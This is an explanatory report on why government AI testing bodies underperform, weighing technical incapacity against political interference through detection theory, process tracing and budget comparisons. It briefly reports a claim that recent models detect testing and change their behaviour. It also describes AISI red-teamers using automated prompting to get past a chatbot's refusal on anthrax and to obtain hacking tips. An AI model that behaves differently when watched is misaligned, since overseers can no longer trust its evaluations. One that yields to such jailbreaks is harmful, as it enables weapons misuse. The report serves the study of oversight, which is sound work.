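# Why government bodies that test or certify AI systems underperform: technical incapacity and political interference

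## What government AI testers and certifiers do, and how they can fail

Several governments now pay people to examine AI models before or soon after their public release. Some work at testing bodies, government organisations that evaluate models and report what the models can do, usually without the power to block them. Others work at certification bodies, which have a government's authority to decide whether a product meets legal requirements. Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because officials worry most about abilities such as planning a cyber attack or helping with a chemical weapon.

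Many government bodies that test or certify AI systems do less than their mandates require. Critics usually say either that the body lacked the skill or money to do the job, or that politicians pressured it. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because hiring more staff will not stop a minister from rewriting a body's findings, and guaranteeing its independence will not make it able to run the tests.

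### The bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It signs voluntary agreements with AI developers, evaluates models for abilities that may threaten national security, and compares American systems with foreign ones. These tasks do not include the power to demand a model from a developer or delay a release. CAISI also had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

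Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it tests leading systems before and after release, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and funds outside research on making AI safer. It has access to unreleased models because companies allow it, and its results inform the companies' decisions.

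The AI Office is the regulator within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. National authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

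Within the month, it used its power to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two batches of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.) If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

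Notified bodies are certifiers, often private companies, that EU countries designate to check products against EU law. Where the law requires this outside check, a manufacturer cannot sell a product that has not passed it. Notified bodies have checked medical devices and lifts for decades, but their work under the AI Act has hardly started because the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

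### The six steps of the work

A testing body that wants to know whether a new model can break into computer networks needs both resources and access. Resources include money, specialists in network security, computing power and software for running the tests. Access is what the tester is allowed to examine, which can be a finished product that anyone can buy, an unreleased model, a version without the safeguards that normally make it refuse hacking requests, or the developer's internal records. Access is harder to get for some models than for others. CAISI could assess GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without asking anyone because Z.ai had released it for anyone to download, but it would need the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model.

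The staff then measure the model's abilities by setting it tasks, such as finding a way into a simulated company network, and recording how often it succeeds and how far it gets. The body's discrimination is how well the resulting scores separate dangerous systems from safe ones. If 5 models out of 20 are dangerous, a body with perfect discrimination gives all 5 higher scores than the other 15, while a body with none ranks the 20 more or less at random, which no later care with the results can fix.

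Someone has to turn the scores into a finding, for example by deciding whether a model that broke into the simulated network on three attempts out of ten is dangerous. The answer depends on the decision threshold, which is how much evidence the body requires before it reports danger. A higher threshold brings fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, even if the measurements are equally good. Setting the threshold is partly a judgement about which mistake is worse, so people with no technical knowledge can have strong views on it.

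Publication may mean a full report, a short summary or a confidential note to ministers and the developer. The findings are then used in decisions, and the bodies differ most at this stage. CAISI and AISI hand their findings to others, who may release the model anyway. The AI Office can act on its own findings, and a notified body's finding determines whether it issues a certificate.

Weakness at an early step also weakens the later ones, because a body without access to an AI system has nothing to measure. But a late step can fail even when the earlier ones went well. If nobody publishes an excellent test, an outsider will find it hard to tell whether anyone ran it.

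### What counts as underperformance

A testing body underperforms when it does less than its mandate requires. The mandate is a better standard than safety, because a model can cause harm even after the body has tested it well and warned about it, and a year without accidents may be luck. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, a commentary on how to measure the quality of government, rejects outcome measures for much the same reason. Educational outcomes, for example, depend more on pupils' families and friends than on what the state provides, so test results are a poor measure of an education ministry. Fukuyama defines governance as how well agents carry out the wishes of their principals (the politicians or legislatures they answer to), whether or not those wishes are good.

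A body judged by its mandate can succeed completely and still leave the public badly protected if the mandate is modest. In that case, the fault lies with whoever wrote the mandate. Mandates also change. CAISI and AISI both began as AI Safety Institutes, and in 2025 each got a new name and a new statement of purpose.

Britain's science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February and explained it ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on AI risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in the department were addressing. Kyle also told it to test models wherever they came from and gave it a new team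 on criminal misuse. The shift was smaller than the new name suggests. Kyle's letter ends by raising the possibility that models themselves could become dangerous, in addition to the people who misuse them. In mid-2026 the institute still listed research on whether AI systems behave as intended and how to control them if they do not.

The American change had a sharper tone. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." CAISI's six tasks were to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards, evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, assess American and rival AI systems, look for hidden vulnerabilities in the rival systems, coordinate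 with other agencies, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". It would also be industry's main point of contact in the government.

The centre took a third name in autumn 2026. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported that President Trump had ordered federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", though with the same legal meaning for the time being. The tasks on the centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost word for word those of 2025, so the standard for judging CAISI has not changed since then. That standard is incomplete, because none of the six tasks is to publish the results of evaluations, and CAISI could claim to have done all six without publishing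 any.

### Capacity, direction and interference

Technical capacity is the staff, knowledge, tools, computing power and money that a body needs to reach correct findings. It is specific to the task, so a team that can test a chatbot's answers about chemistry may not know how to test a system that works unattended for two days.

Political interference is pressure by office-holders that changes who works at a body, what it tests, what it concludes or what it publishes, either outside the body's legal mandate or for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Political direction is the lawful setting of a body's goals, budget and priorities by elected or appointed officials. Kyle's letter is an example of direction, because a minister with authority over the institute changed its priorities, gave reasons to a parliamentary committee and placed a copy in the libraries of both Houses. The letter does not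 restrict what the institute may conclude about any model. Someone who thinks it was a mistake to drop bias can still accept that Kyle had the authority to make that decision.

The nearest recent example of political interference is only a suspected one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cited two anonymous former government officials who said that CAISI officials had recently been told of a wish for them to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted, while others expect the closer tie to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Informal reporting is not in itself interference, but a White House official could use it to interfere, for example by having CAISI drop a finding about biological weapons because the developer was a political ally.

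Direction is harder to distinguish from interference at CAISI than at a body with a statute, because a commerce secretary who can rewrite the centre's mission in a press statement can present almost any instruction as direction. Identifying interference therefore depends mostly on the other half of the definition, the reasons behind an instruction, which officials seldom write down.

### Where the distinction comes from

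Scholars and officials distinguished technical incapacity from political interference well before anyone tested AI models. Fukuyama proposes judging any part of a government by its capacity and its autonomy. Capacity consists of resources and the professionalism of the staff. Autonomy depends on how politicians issue their mandates. An air force told only to buy a good fighter jet has more autonomy than one told to buy it from contractors in particular congressional districts.

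Fukuyama argues that more autonomy improves the quality of government up to a point, then worsens it. At one extreme, officials have no room for judgement, and in one of the worst forms politicians control all hiring and promotion. At the other, officials choose their own goals, as the armed forces of Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second did when they took over foreign policy. The best level of autonomy depends on capacity. Highly trained professionals do better with wide discretion, while an office full of incompetent, self-dealing appointees does better under tight rules. If he is right, technical incapacity and political interference interact, and freeing a testing body from political control before it can test competently may make its work worse.

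Fukuyama drew the curves as hypotheses, without data. According to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013), the scholars who replied were mostly critical, and one common complaint was that he neglected governance by private actors. The complaint has some merit for AI testing, where private companies own the models and, outside the EU, largely decide what a government tester may see.

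Low autonomy also includes more than interference. Politicians can lawfully cripple an agency by giving it too many rules or conflicting tasks. Fukuyama's example is Amtrak, the American passenger railway, which could become profitable if Congress did not require it to serve small rural communities. CAISI may be a milder case, since it both tests the industry's products and serves as the industry's contact point in government.

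Research on bank supervision makes a similar distinction. *The Making of Good Supervision* (Elliott, Narain and colleagues, 2010), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff paper written after the 2008 financial crisis, observed that most countries had worked under broadly the same rules, but their supervisors had behaved quite differently. The paper attributes good supervision to the ability to supervise and the will to act. It defines the will to act as a readiness to intrude, question common wisdom and make unpopular decisions, and considers it particularly difficult to develop.

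A summary by the IMF (2010) divides what good bank supervision requires into ability and will. Ability includes legal authority, stable funding and clear decision-making. Will includes clear objectives, accountability, strict ethics codes, and independence from political and industry pressure. The summary also puts skilled staff under will rather than ability, which makes sense because a supervisor who does not understand a bank's accounts will hesitate to contradict the bank. Timid behaviour is therefore weak evidence of political pressure, since it may come from a lack of knowledge.

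More than a decade later, Adrian, Melo and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Stability Needs Supervisors With the Ability and Will to Act*, reported that more than half of jurisdictions still fell short on independence and a clear mandate, on internal governance, or on resources. Because the figure combines these shortcomings, it shows that weak supervision is common but gives little evidence about which cause is more common.

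### Explanations that the two causes leave out

The IMF's "ability" and "will" cover more than technical capacity and freedom from political interference. Ability includes legal authority, and will includes independence from industry. A body can therefore fail even if its staff are competent and no politician interferes.

A testing or certifying body may lack legal authority. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Until then, the AI Office could not have punished a provider, however skilled and independent its staff were. Its capacity was also in doubt. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the enforcement powers took effect, cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the Office's planned staffing and budget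 inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Poor preparation can also delay legal authority. EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their national authorities.

The science of measuring AI systems may be too immature for anyone to reach a reliable finding. Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees, but recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost argues that even full access to a model's internal parameters and training logs does not solve this. The claim rests on one analyst's ratings of six oversight arrangements, from sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of AI companies. Rost concedes that the sample cannot show whether oversight weakens because the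 systems are more capable or because the institutions overseeing the most capable ones happen to be weakly designed. But if Rost is right about test detection, a body could double its staff and still report that a dangerous model is safe.

The remaining rival explanation is industry capture, in which a public body is steered towards the interests of the firms it oversees. Elliott and colleagues list it among the things that weaken a supervisor's will to act. Testing bodies that depend on voluntary access have a reason not to annoy the companies that grant it. They also recruit from those companies. AISI's chief technology officer, for example, used to lead a team at OpenAI. The appointment adds technical capacity. A sceptic might also see it as a capture risk, but the appointment alone is not enough evidence to tell whether it is one. Capture and political interference can also occur together.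 The critics in the Associated Press story fear that CAISI will mute its findings in deference to the technology industry, under pressure that comes through the White House.

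## How to tell incapacity from interference

When a testing body fails to report a danger, outsiders rarely know whether the staff missed it or a minister stopped them from reporting it. Methods from psychology, economics and political science can help distinguish the two, but they require information that governments seldom release.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Anyone who counts only a body's missed dangers, and not its false alarms, loses most of the evidence about why it missed them.

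Two hypothetical bodies each test 100 dangerous models and 100 safe ones. Body A flags 60 of the dangerous models and 40 of the safe ones. Body B also flags 60 of the dangerous models, but only 2 of the safe ones. Both miss 40 per cent of the dangerous models, so they would look equally bad in a newspaper report that covered only the misses.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two bodies. In this theory, every test produces a score for how dangerous a model looks. Dangerous models tend to score higher than safe ones, but the scores of the two groups overlap, and the body flags every model above some cut-off. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups' average scores, and the decision threshold is the position of the cut-off. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, two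 formulas recover these quantities from the error rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of dangerous models that the body flags, and F is the share of safe models that it flags. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. The value d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures discrimination and is 0 for a body that guesses. The value c measures the threshold for flagging a model. It is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the two groups and positive when the body requires more evidence of danger than that.

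Body A has a d′ of about 0.51 and a c of 0, while body B has a d′ of about 2.31 and a c of about 0.90. Given one dangerous and one safe model at random, A would score the dangerous one higher about 64% of the time and B about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. A misses dangerous models because it can barely tell them from safe ones. B can tell them apart very well but misses dangerous ones because it has set a threshold that is lenient to developers.

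With the same staff and tests, B could move its cut-off to the midpoint and catch about 88 per cent of the dangerous models while flagging 12 per cent of the safe ones. A would have to flag about 74 per cent of the safe models to catch the same share of dangerous ones. If a minister ordered A to raise as few false alarms as B does at its current cut-off, A would catch only about 6 per cent of the dangerous models.

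One would expect B's figures if officials had pressured a capable body to avoid bad news, but also if the body were following a lawful policy. The best threshold depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Under the theory's assumptions, B's threshold is the best if one model in nine is dangerous and the two mistakes are equally bad, or if half of all models are dangerous and a false alarm is eight times as bad as a miss. An elected government may hold either view and may lawfully tell a testing body to act on it. A high c is therefore a reason to ask who set the threshold and why, but it does not prove interference.

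Interference can also lower d′, which makes it look like incompetence. Suppose a third invented body discriminates as well as B and puts its cut-off at the midpoint, but half of the models come from companies with friends in government, and pressure stops it from flagging any of those models. Across all models, its H would be about 0.44 and its F about 0.06, giving a d′ of only 1.38. An analyst who didn't calculate the error rates separately for favoured and unfavoured companies would underrate the staff.

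All these calculations require knowing which models were dangerous, and usually nobody does. A model that a body cleared may be dangerous even though nobody has misused it yet. If a developer adds safeguards after a warning, the absence of harm does not show that the warning was wrong. The samples are also small. A body that flagged three out of five dangerous models would have the same H as A and B, but its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. Researchers could partly address these problems by giving a body a mix of harmless models and models built to have known dangerous abilities. That would measure the body's discrimination, but not how it would treat a real model from a powerful company.

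### Skill and caution among radiologists

Economists have separated doctors' diagnostic skill from their threshold for making a diagnosis, without knowing the correct diagnosis in every case. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) studied radiologists who read chest X-rays in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Some diagnose pneumonia much more often than others. Much of the earlier research on such differences assumed that everyone judged cases equally well and that some were just more cautious.

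The design relied on patients generally going to whichever radiologist was on duty, so that after allowing for time and place, each radiologist saw much the same mix of patients. It also relied on missed cases tending to come to light, because untreated pneumonia gets worse. The researchers counted a miss whenever a patient who went home without a diagnosis received one within ten days. They could not count false alarms, because it is often impossible to tell whether a patient had pneumonia once they have taken antibiotics. The final sample contained about 4.7 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists.

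In the data, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, which differences in caution alone cannot explain. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases, because each extra diagnosis would either catch a real case or treat a healthy patient, which leaves the number of misses unchanged. The result held in analyses with 1,024 different combinations of controls for patients' characteristics.

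They then fitted a statistical model in which each radiologist had a level of skill and a view of how bad each kind of mistake was. On average, the radiologists behaved as if a miss were about 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Differences in skill explained 39 per cent of the variation in their decisions and 78 per cent of the variation in outcomes. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, which again include bell curves, but the simpler finding that skill differs does not.

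Chan and colleagues also found that less skilled radiologists set lower thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia. This was sensible, because a radiologist who is less able to tell who has pneumonia, and who strongly fears missing a case, should treat more people. Forcing all radiologists to diagnose at the same rate could therefore have made patients worse off. In a testing body, lower skill might instead raise the threshold. Staff who distrusted their tests, and who feared wrongly accusing a company more than failing to report a danger, would sensibly demand more evidence before reporting one.

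AI testing lacks nearly everything the radiologist study needed. There are only a handful of government testing bodies and at most a few dozen frontier models at a time. Nobody assigns the models to bodies at random, and no clear diagnosis ten days later shows what the tests missed. Part of the study's logic might still be useful. If two bodies test the same models, and one both raises more alarms and misses more of the dangers that later come to light, that body has worse tests, regardless of its politics.

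Even a perfect copy of the radiologist study would not explain why a testing body sets its threshold where it does. A radiologist's caution is largely a personal judgement, but a testing body's may come from its mandate, a minister's phone call or worry about losing access to a company's next model. Finding out which requires evidence about how people made a particular decision.

### Evidence from a single case

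Political scientists call this kind of investigation process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test that a piece of evidence can provide, building on Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997).

An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. For interference, one hoop test is whether an office-holder, or someone acting for one, knew about a finding before the body softened it. If nobody outside the laboratory had heard of the finding by then, interference cannot explain the change. If the minister's office had an early copy, interference remains possible, but ministers' offices often receive early copies for ordinary reasons. For incapacity, one hoop test is whether early drafts omit the danger, because if a draft describes it, an inability to find it cannot explain why the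 final report leaves it out.

Passing a smoking-gun test confirms an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only modestly. A message asking the director to drop a finding because the developer is a political ally would be a smoking gun for interference. Officials rarely put such requests in writing, so the lack of a message is poor evidence that nobody made one. A log showing that staff had accidentally switched off the software tools a model needed for its task would come close to a smoking gun for incapacity.

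Collier's other two categories are the straw in the wind, which shifts belief only slightly, and the doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals. Collier warns against treating the four categories as rigid, and Mahoney, another methodologist, adds that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straws in the wind when there is considerable doubt about them. For example, an anonymous official's story of political pressure might be a smoking gun if true, but it should count for much less until someone confirms it.

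An analyst can use odds to combine several pieces of imperfect evidence. The analyst starts with the odds of incapacity against interference, then multiplies them, for each new piece of evidence, by the ratio of its probability under incapacity to its probability under interference.

Suppose an analyst investigating another invented body starts with odds of 1:1 between interference and incapacity, then learns that the body has withheld a finished report for months. The analyst puts the probability of this at 0.6 if the problem is interference and 0.1 if it is incapacity, since an incapable body would more often fail to finish the report. The ratio of these probabilities is 6, so the odds become 6:1 in favour of interference.

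The analyst then learns that the report missed flaws that other testers found with similar access and time. Testers with better access might have found more without being more skilled. The analyst puts the probability of such a miss at 0.2 if interference is the explanation and 0.6 if incapacity is. The ratio of one third lowers the odds of interference over incapacity to 2:1, or a probability of about 67 per cent.

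This result depends on the analyst's guesses about both the probabilities and the starting odds. Incapable bodies may withhold finished reports more often than the analyst assumed, because nobody there knows how to prepare a technical report for release. If the probability is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the final odds of interference to incapacity become 2:3, so incapacity is the more likely explanation. If the probability stays at 0.1 but the analyst starts with odds of 1:4, the final odds are 1:2, which also favors incapacity.

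Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. That would be false if the body held back its report because the outside testers' results embarrassed it. Writing the numbers down does not remove these problems, but it lets a critic see which number to dispute.

The details of a delay could also help the analyst identify its cause. Wang (2026) argues that different causes can produce the same general type of outcome but with different features. A shortage of staff would probably delay most of a body's reports, especially those on the most complicated models. Political pressure would delay the reports that embarrassed an office-holder or a favoured company, and might leave a finished report untouched for months. A list of all the body's late reports would therefore be more useful than the length of one delay.

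### When both causes operate

The odds calculation treats interference and incapacity as if only one of them could be true. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, objects that explanations very rarely exclude each other, although most guidance on process tracing assumes they do. Collier endorsed Zaks's wider set of relationships between explanations in a 2019 addendum. Two causes can work independently, as when an underfunded body misses half the dangers and a minister suppresses its reports on some of the rest. They can also work through each other. A minister who interferes by appointing a loyal but unqualified director reduces the body's capacity, and the body then has less convincing evidence to use in resisting the next demand.

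When both causes may be at work, proof of interference does not rule out incapacity, and the odds between them can mislead. One solution is to treat the combination as a separate explanation. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) does this with a murder that has two suspects. Adam may have acted alone, Bertrand may have acted alone, or Bertrand may have lured the victim to the place where Adam committed the murder. At most one of these accounts can be true, even though both men could be guilty.

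The same step changes the result for the invented testing body. The table is based on two assumptions. The first is that the three explanations start out equally likely, and the second is that when both causes operate, each produces its typical symptom as often as it would alone.

| Explanation | Withholds a finished report | Misses flaws others found | Both symptoms | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
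| Interference only | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 22% |
| Incapacity only | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 11% |
| Both causes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 67% |

Interference alone is still twice as likely as incapacity alone, but the combination of the two, which the earlier calculation left out, is now the most likely explanation. A government that relied on the 2:1 odds might guarantee the body's independence and leave its tests as bad as before. The table still has no rows for a lack of legal authority, immature science or industry capture, so these explanations cannot gain any probability, however well they fit the evidence.

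### Comparisons and staff surveys

An analyst can tell incapacity from interference with less guesswork by comparing several bodies, or one body over time. If two bodies test the same model with the same access and the one with fewer specialists misses more, incapacity is a natural explanation. An analyst can also compare a body's work before and after a change of government, because a new minister can arrive overnight while the staff's skills change slowly.

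Suppose a testing body took an average of 30 days to publish a finished report before an election that changed the government, and 90 days afterwards. Over the same period, a similar body abroad went from 30 days to 50 because the models had become more complicated to describe. The foreign body's increase suggests that the first body would have taken about 20 days longer anyway, which leaves 40 days attributable to the change of government.

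Those 40 days could have a cause other than interference. The new government may have lawfully changed the body's priorities or cut its budget, and experienced staff may have left. Interference becomes more likely if the delays began before any change in budget or staff and affected only politically awkward reports. Comparisons between so few bodies are also unreliable. CAISI and AISI both changed course in 2025, so neither can be used to estimate what would have happened to the other without such a change.

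A body's staff know things that no outside comparison can reveal. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has surveyed federal scientists about both political pressure and the resources for their work. Asking the same people about both matters because researchers who ask about only one cause are likely to find only that one. But answering is voluntary, and scientists with a grievance may be more likely to reply.

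The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined only interference for its report *Scientific Integrity* (2022). It asked four federal health agencies for any internal allegations of political interference in scientific decisions between 2010 and 2021, and they identified none. But employees at three of them, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, told GAO they had seen what they considered political interference and had not reported it. Some feared retaliation, some did not know how to report it, and others assumed their leaders already knew. A few believed the interference had led to scientific findings being altered or suppressed. None of the four agencies had a procedure that defined political interference or explained how to report it.

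A lack of staff complaints is very weak evidence that nobody interfered. If staff are afraid to complain or do not know where to do so, there will probably be no complaints whether or not interference occurred.

GAO's evidence cannot show how common interference was. GAO interviewed 16 employees, ran a confidential hotline for two months and did not verify the accounts it received. It chose some of the offices because of earlier allegations about them. At the health department's request, an agency liaison sat in on the interviews unless the employee objected, which may have made some employees less candid.

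Surveys about capacity can miss a lack of skill, because an employee who lacks the skill to find a danger does not know what the test missed, whereas one who deletes a paragraph on a minister's orders knows about it. Staff can report a shortage of time or computing power more reliably than a gap in their own knowledge, so outsiders also have to check the work.

Survey questions about particular events would probably produce better evidence than questions about general morale. Researchers could ask staff whether anyone outside the team had tried to change a conclusion in the past year, who it was and what reason they gave. They could also ask whether the team had abandoned a test it thought necessary, and what it had lacked. Answers to both questions about the same model would show where interference and incapacity overlapped.

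### How much proof an accusation needs

The most careful standard of proof in this area comes from research on industry capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers blame capture for almost any regulatory failure and treat a plausible explanation as a proven one. By analogy, if a father and son quarrel bitterly a few days before the father is murdered, the quarrel is a reason to investigate the son but not enough to convict him.

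In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the commission that regulated the railways to side with them more as it grew older. Later writers repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence that the industry had captured the commission. But the letter is only a prediction by someone with an interest in the matter, so it does not show what the commission went on to do.

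Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, anyone who alleges capture has to do three things. They must say what the public interest requires, in terms that argument and evidence could refute. They must show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because it might have benefited through coincidence, through a mistake or as a by-product of a good rule.

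Requiring evidence of intent is controversial because firms have strong reasons to hide it. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture this way, but they think false accusations are currently the more common mistake.

Defining the public interest may be harder still. Engstrom (2013) points out that every argument about capture depends on judging what policy would have looked like if it had served the public, which is difficult. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket looking for the public interest in the statutes Congress has passed. This is close to judging a testing body by its mandate, and it is harder to apply to a body without a statute, such as CAISI.

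Adapted to political interference, the standard would require an accuser to show three things: that a mandate or written procedure set out what the body should have done, that the body departed from it in a way the evidence about the AI model does not explain, and that an office-holder's act plausibly caused the departure. The anonymous accounts of a wish for CAISI to report informally to a White House office provide, at most, part of the third.

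Accusations of incapacity need the same scrutiny as accusations of interference, but critics often base them only on a small budget. A small budget makes incapacity plausible but isn't enough to establish it. To make the case, a critic should show that a competent tester with the same access could have done the task, that the body lacked something specific, and that this lack caused the failure.

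Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from having it. They expect the weak form to be much more common. Interference can vary in the same way, so a testing body whose reports ministers sometimes delay may still be worth keeping.

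### Dividing the blame

Even with good evidence of both causes, it may be impossible to say how much of a failure each one explains. A dangerous model leads to action only if the body gets adequate access, detects the danger and reports it, and someone then acts on the report. Suppose the chances of success at these four steps are 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of action is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.072, or about 7 in 100.

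Suppose also that detection is poor because the staff lack skill, and reporting is poor because of political pressure. Doubling the chance of either detection or reporting raises the overall figure to 0.144, and doubling both raises it to 0.288. Whichever repair the government makes second, training the staff or protecting their independence, adds twice as much as the first and so will seem to deserve two thirds of the credit.

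The calculation assumes that fixing one step leaves the others unchanged, which may be too optimistic. Better tests could produce more findings that ministers dislike, and so more pressure not to report them. If detection doubled to 0.8 but that pressure halved reporting to 0.2, the chance of action would still be 0.072, and the government might wrongly conclude that the training had been useless.

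## Money, pay, staff and leadership

To detect dangers, a testing body needs money for specialists, software and computing time, and the specialists have to be willing to work there. The American and British governments spend very different amounts on this, but the gap is hard to measure because the published figures mix annual budgets with multi-year totals and grants with loans.

### How money becomes testing ability

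Much of the work at AISI is attacking models. The New York Times watched four AISI experts trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. The same group got hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. This work requires someone who can write the algorithm, someone who can tell whether the anthrax recipe would work, and enough computing power to keep sending prompts.

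Money also determines how often a body can repeat a test. Suppose an AI system can break into a simulated network in 5 per cent of its attempts. The chance of seeing no successes is 60 per cent in ten attempts, but only 8 per cent in 50. If each attempt costs $2,000, testing the system on ten tasks like this costs $200,000 with ten attempts per task and $1 million with 50. A body that can afford only ten attempts per task will be worse at telling dangerous systems from safe ones, even if its staff are just as good.

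These sums grow as the tasks get longer. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

### Reconciling the budgets

CAISI received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That sum is a maximum. Congress's statement explaining the spending agreement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's work on AI but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

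Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a higher figure of about $15 million for this year. The extra $5 million is half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies. CAISI is spreading the loan over two years. When the loan runs out, CAISI will return to $10 million a year unless Congress raises the appropriation.

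A third figure, $30 million, is the total since CAISI's founding, which matches three years at $10 million. It comes from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI policy.

Mint reports that AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million and that the British government gave it £240 million in 2025. That sum would last more than three and a half years at the annual budget, so it is probably meant to cover several years. The New York Times reports £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing, which is presumably a total over the institute's life.

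Transformer writes that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Most of the difference comes from whether the loan is counted. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used, which is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million and 8.8 times its $10 million.

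The gap is about to widen, because on 24 October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article does not give the period the money covers. Spread over three years, it would raise AISI's annual budget to about £106 million. The £120 million is worth about $160 million, or 16 times CAISI's annual appropriation.

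AISI has roughly 100 employees. Transformer reports that this is more than three times CAISI's staff, which implies that CAISI has about 30 people. If it has 30, and each costs $250,000 a year including benefits and office space, staff would cost $7.5 million and leave $2.5 million of CAISI's appropriation for computing, contractors and everything else. AISI has about $880,000 per employee, although some of that funds outside research.

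These budget figures don't show how much computing power either body has. Computing power for classified work is scarce across the American government. Salvador and colleagues report that US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 advanced AI chips for its classified networks in 2025. Its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much. That year, companies were building data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. CAISI would face the same shortage whenever a test required classified information, as a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons might.

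### Pay limits and hiring

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. According to Salvador and colleagues, the 2025 salary limit for almost all federal technical staff was $195,200. Without special permission, bonuses can raise their total pay to no more than $250,600. The median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000.

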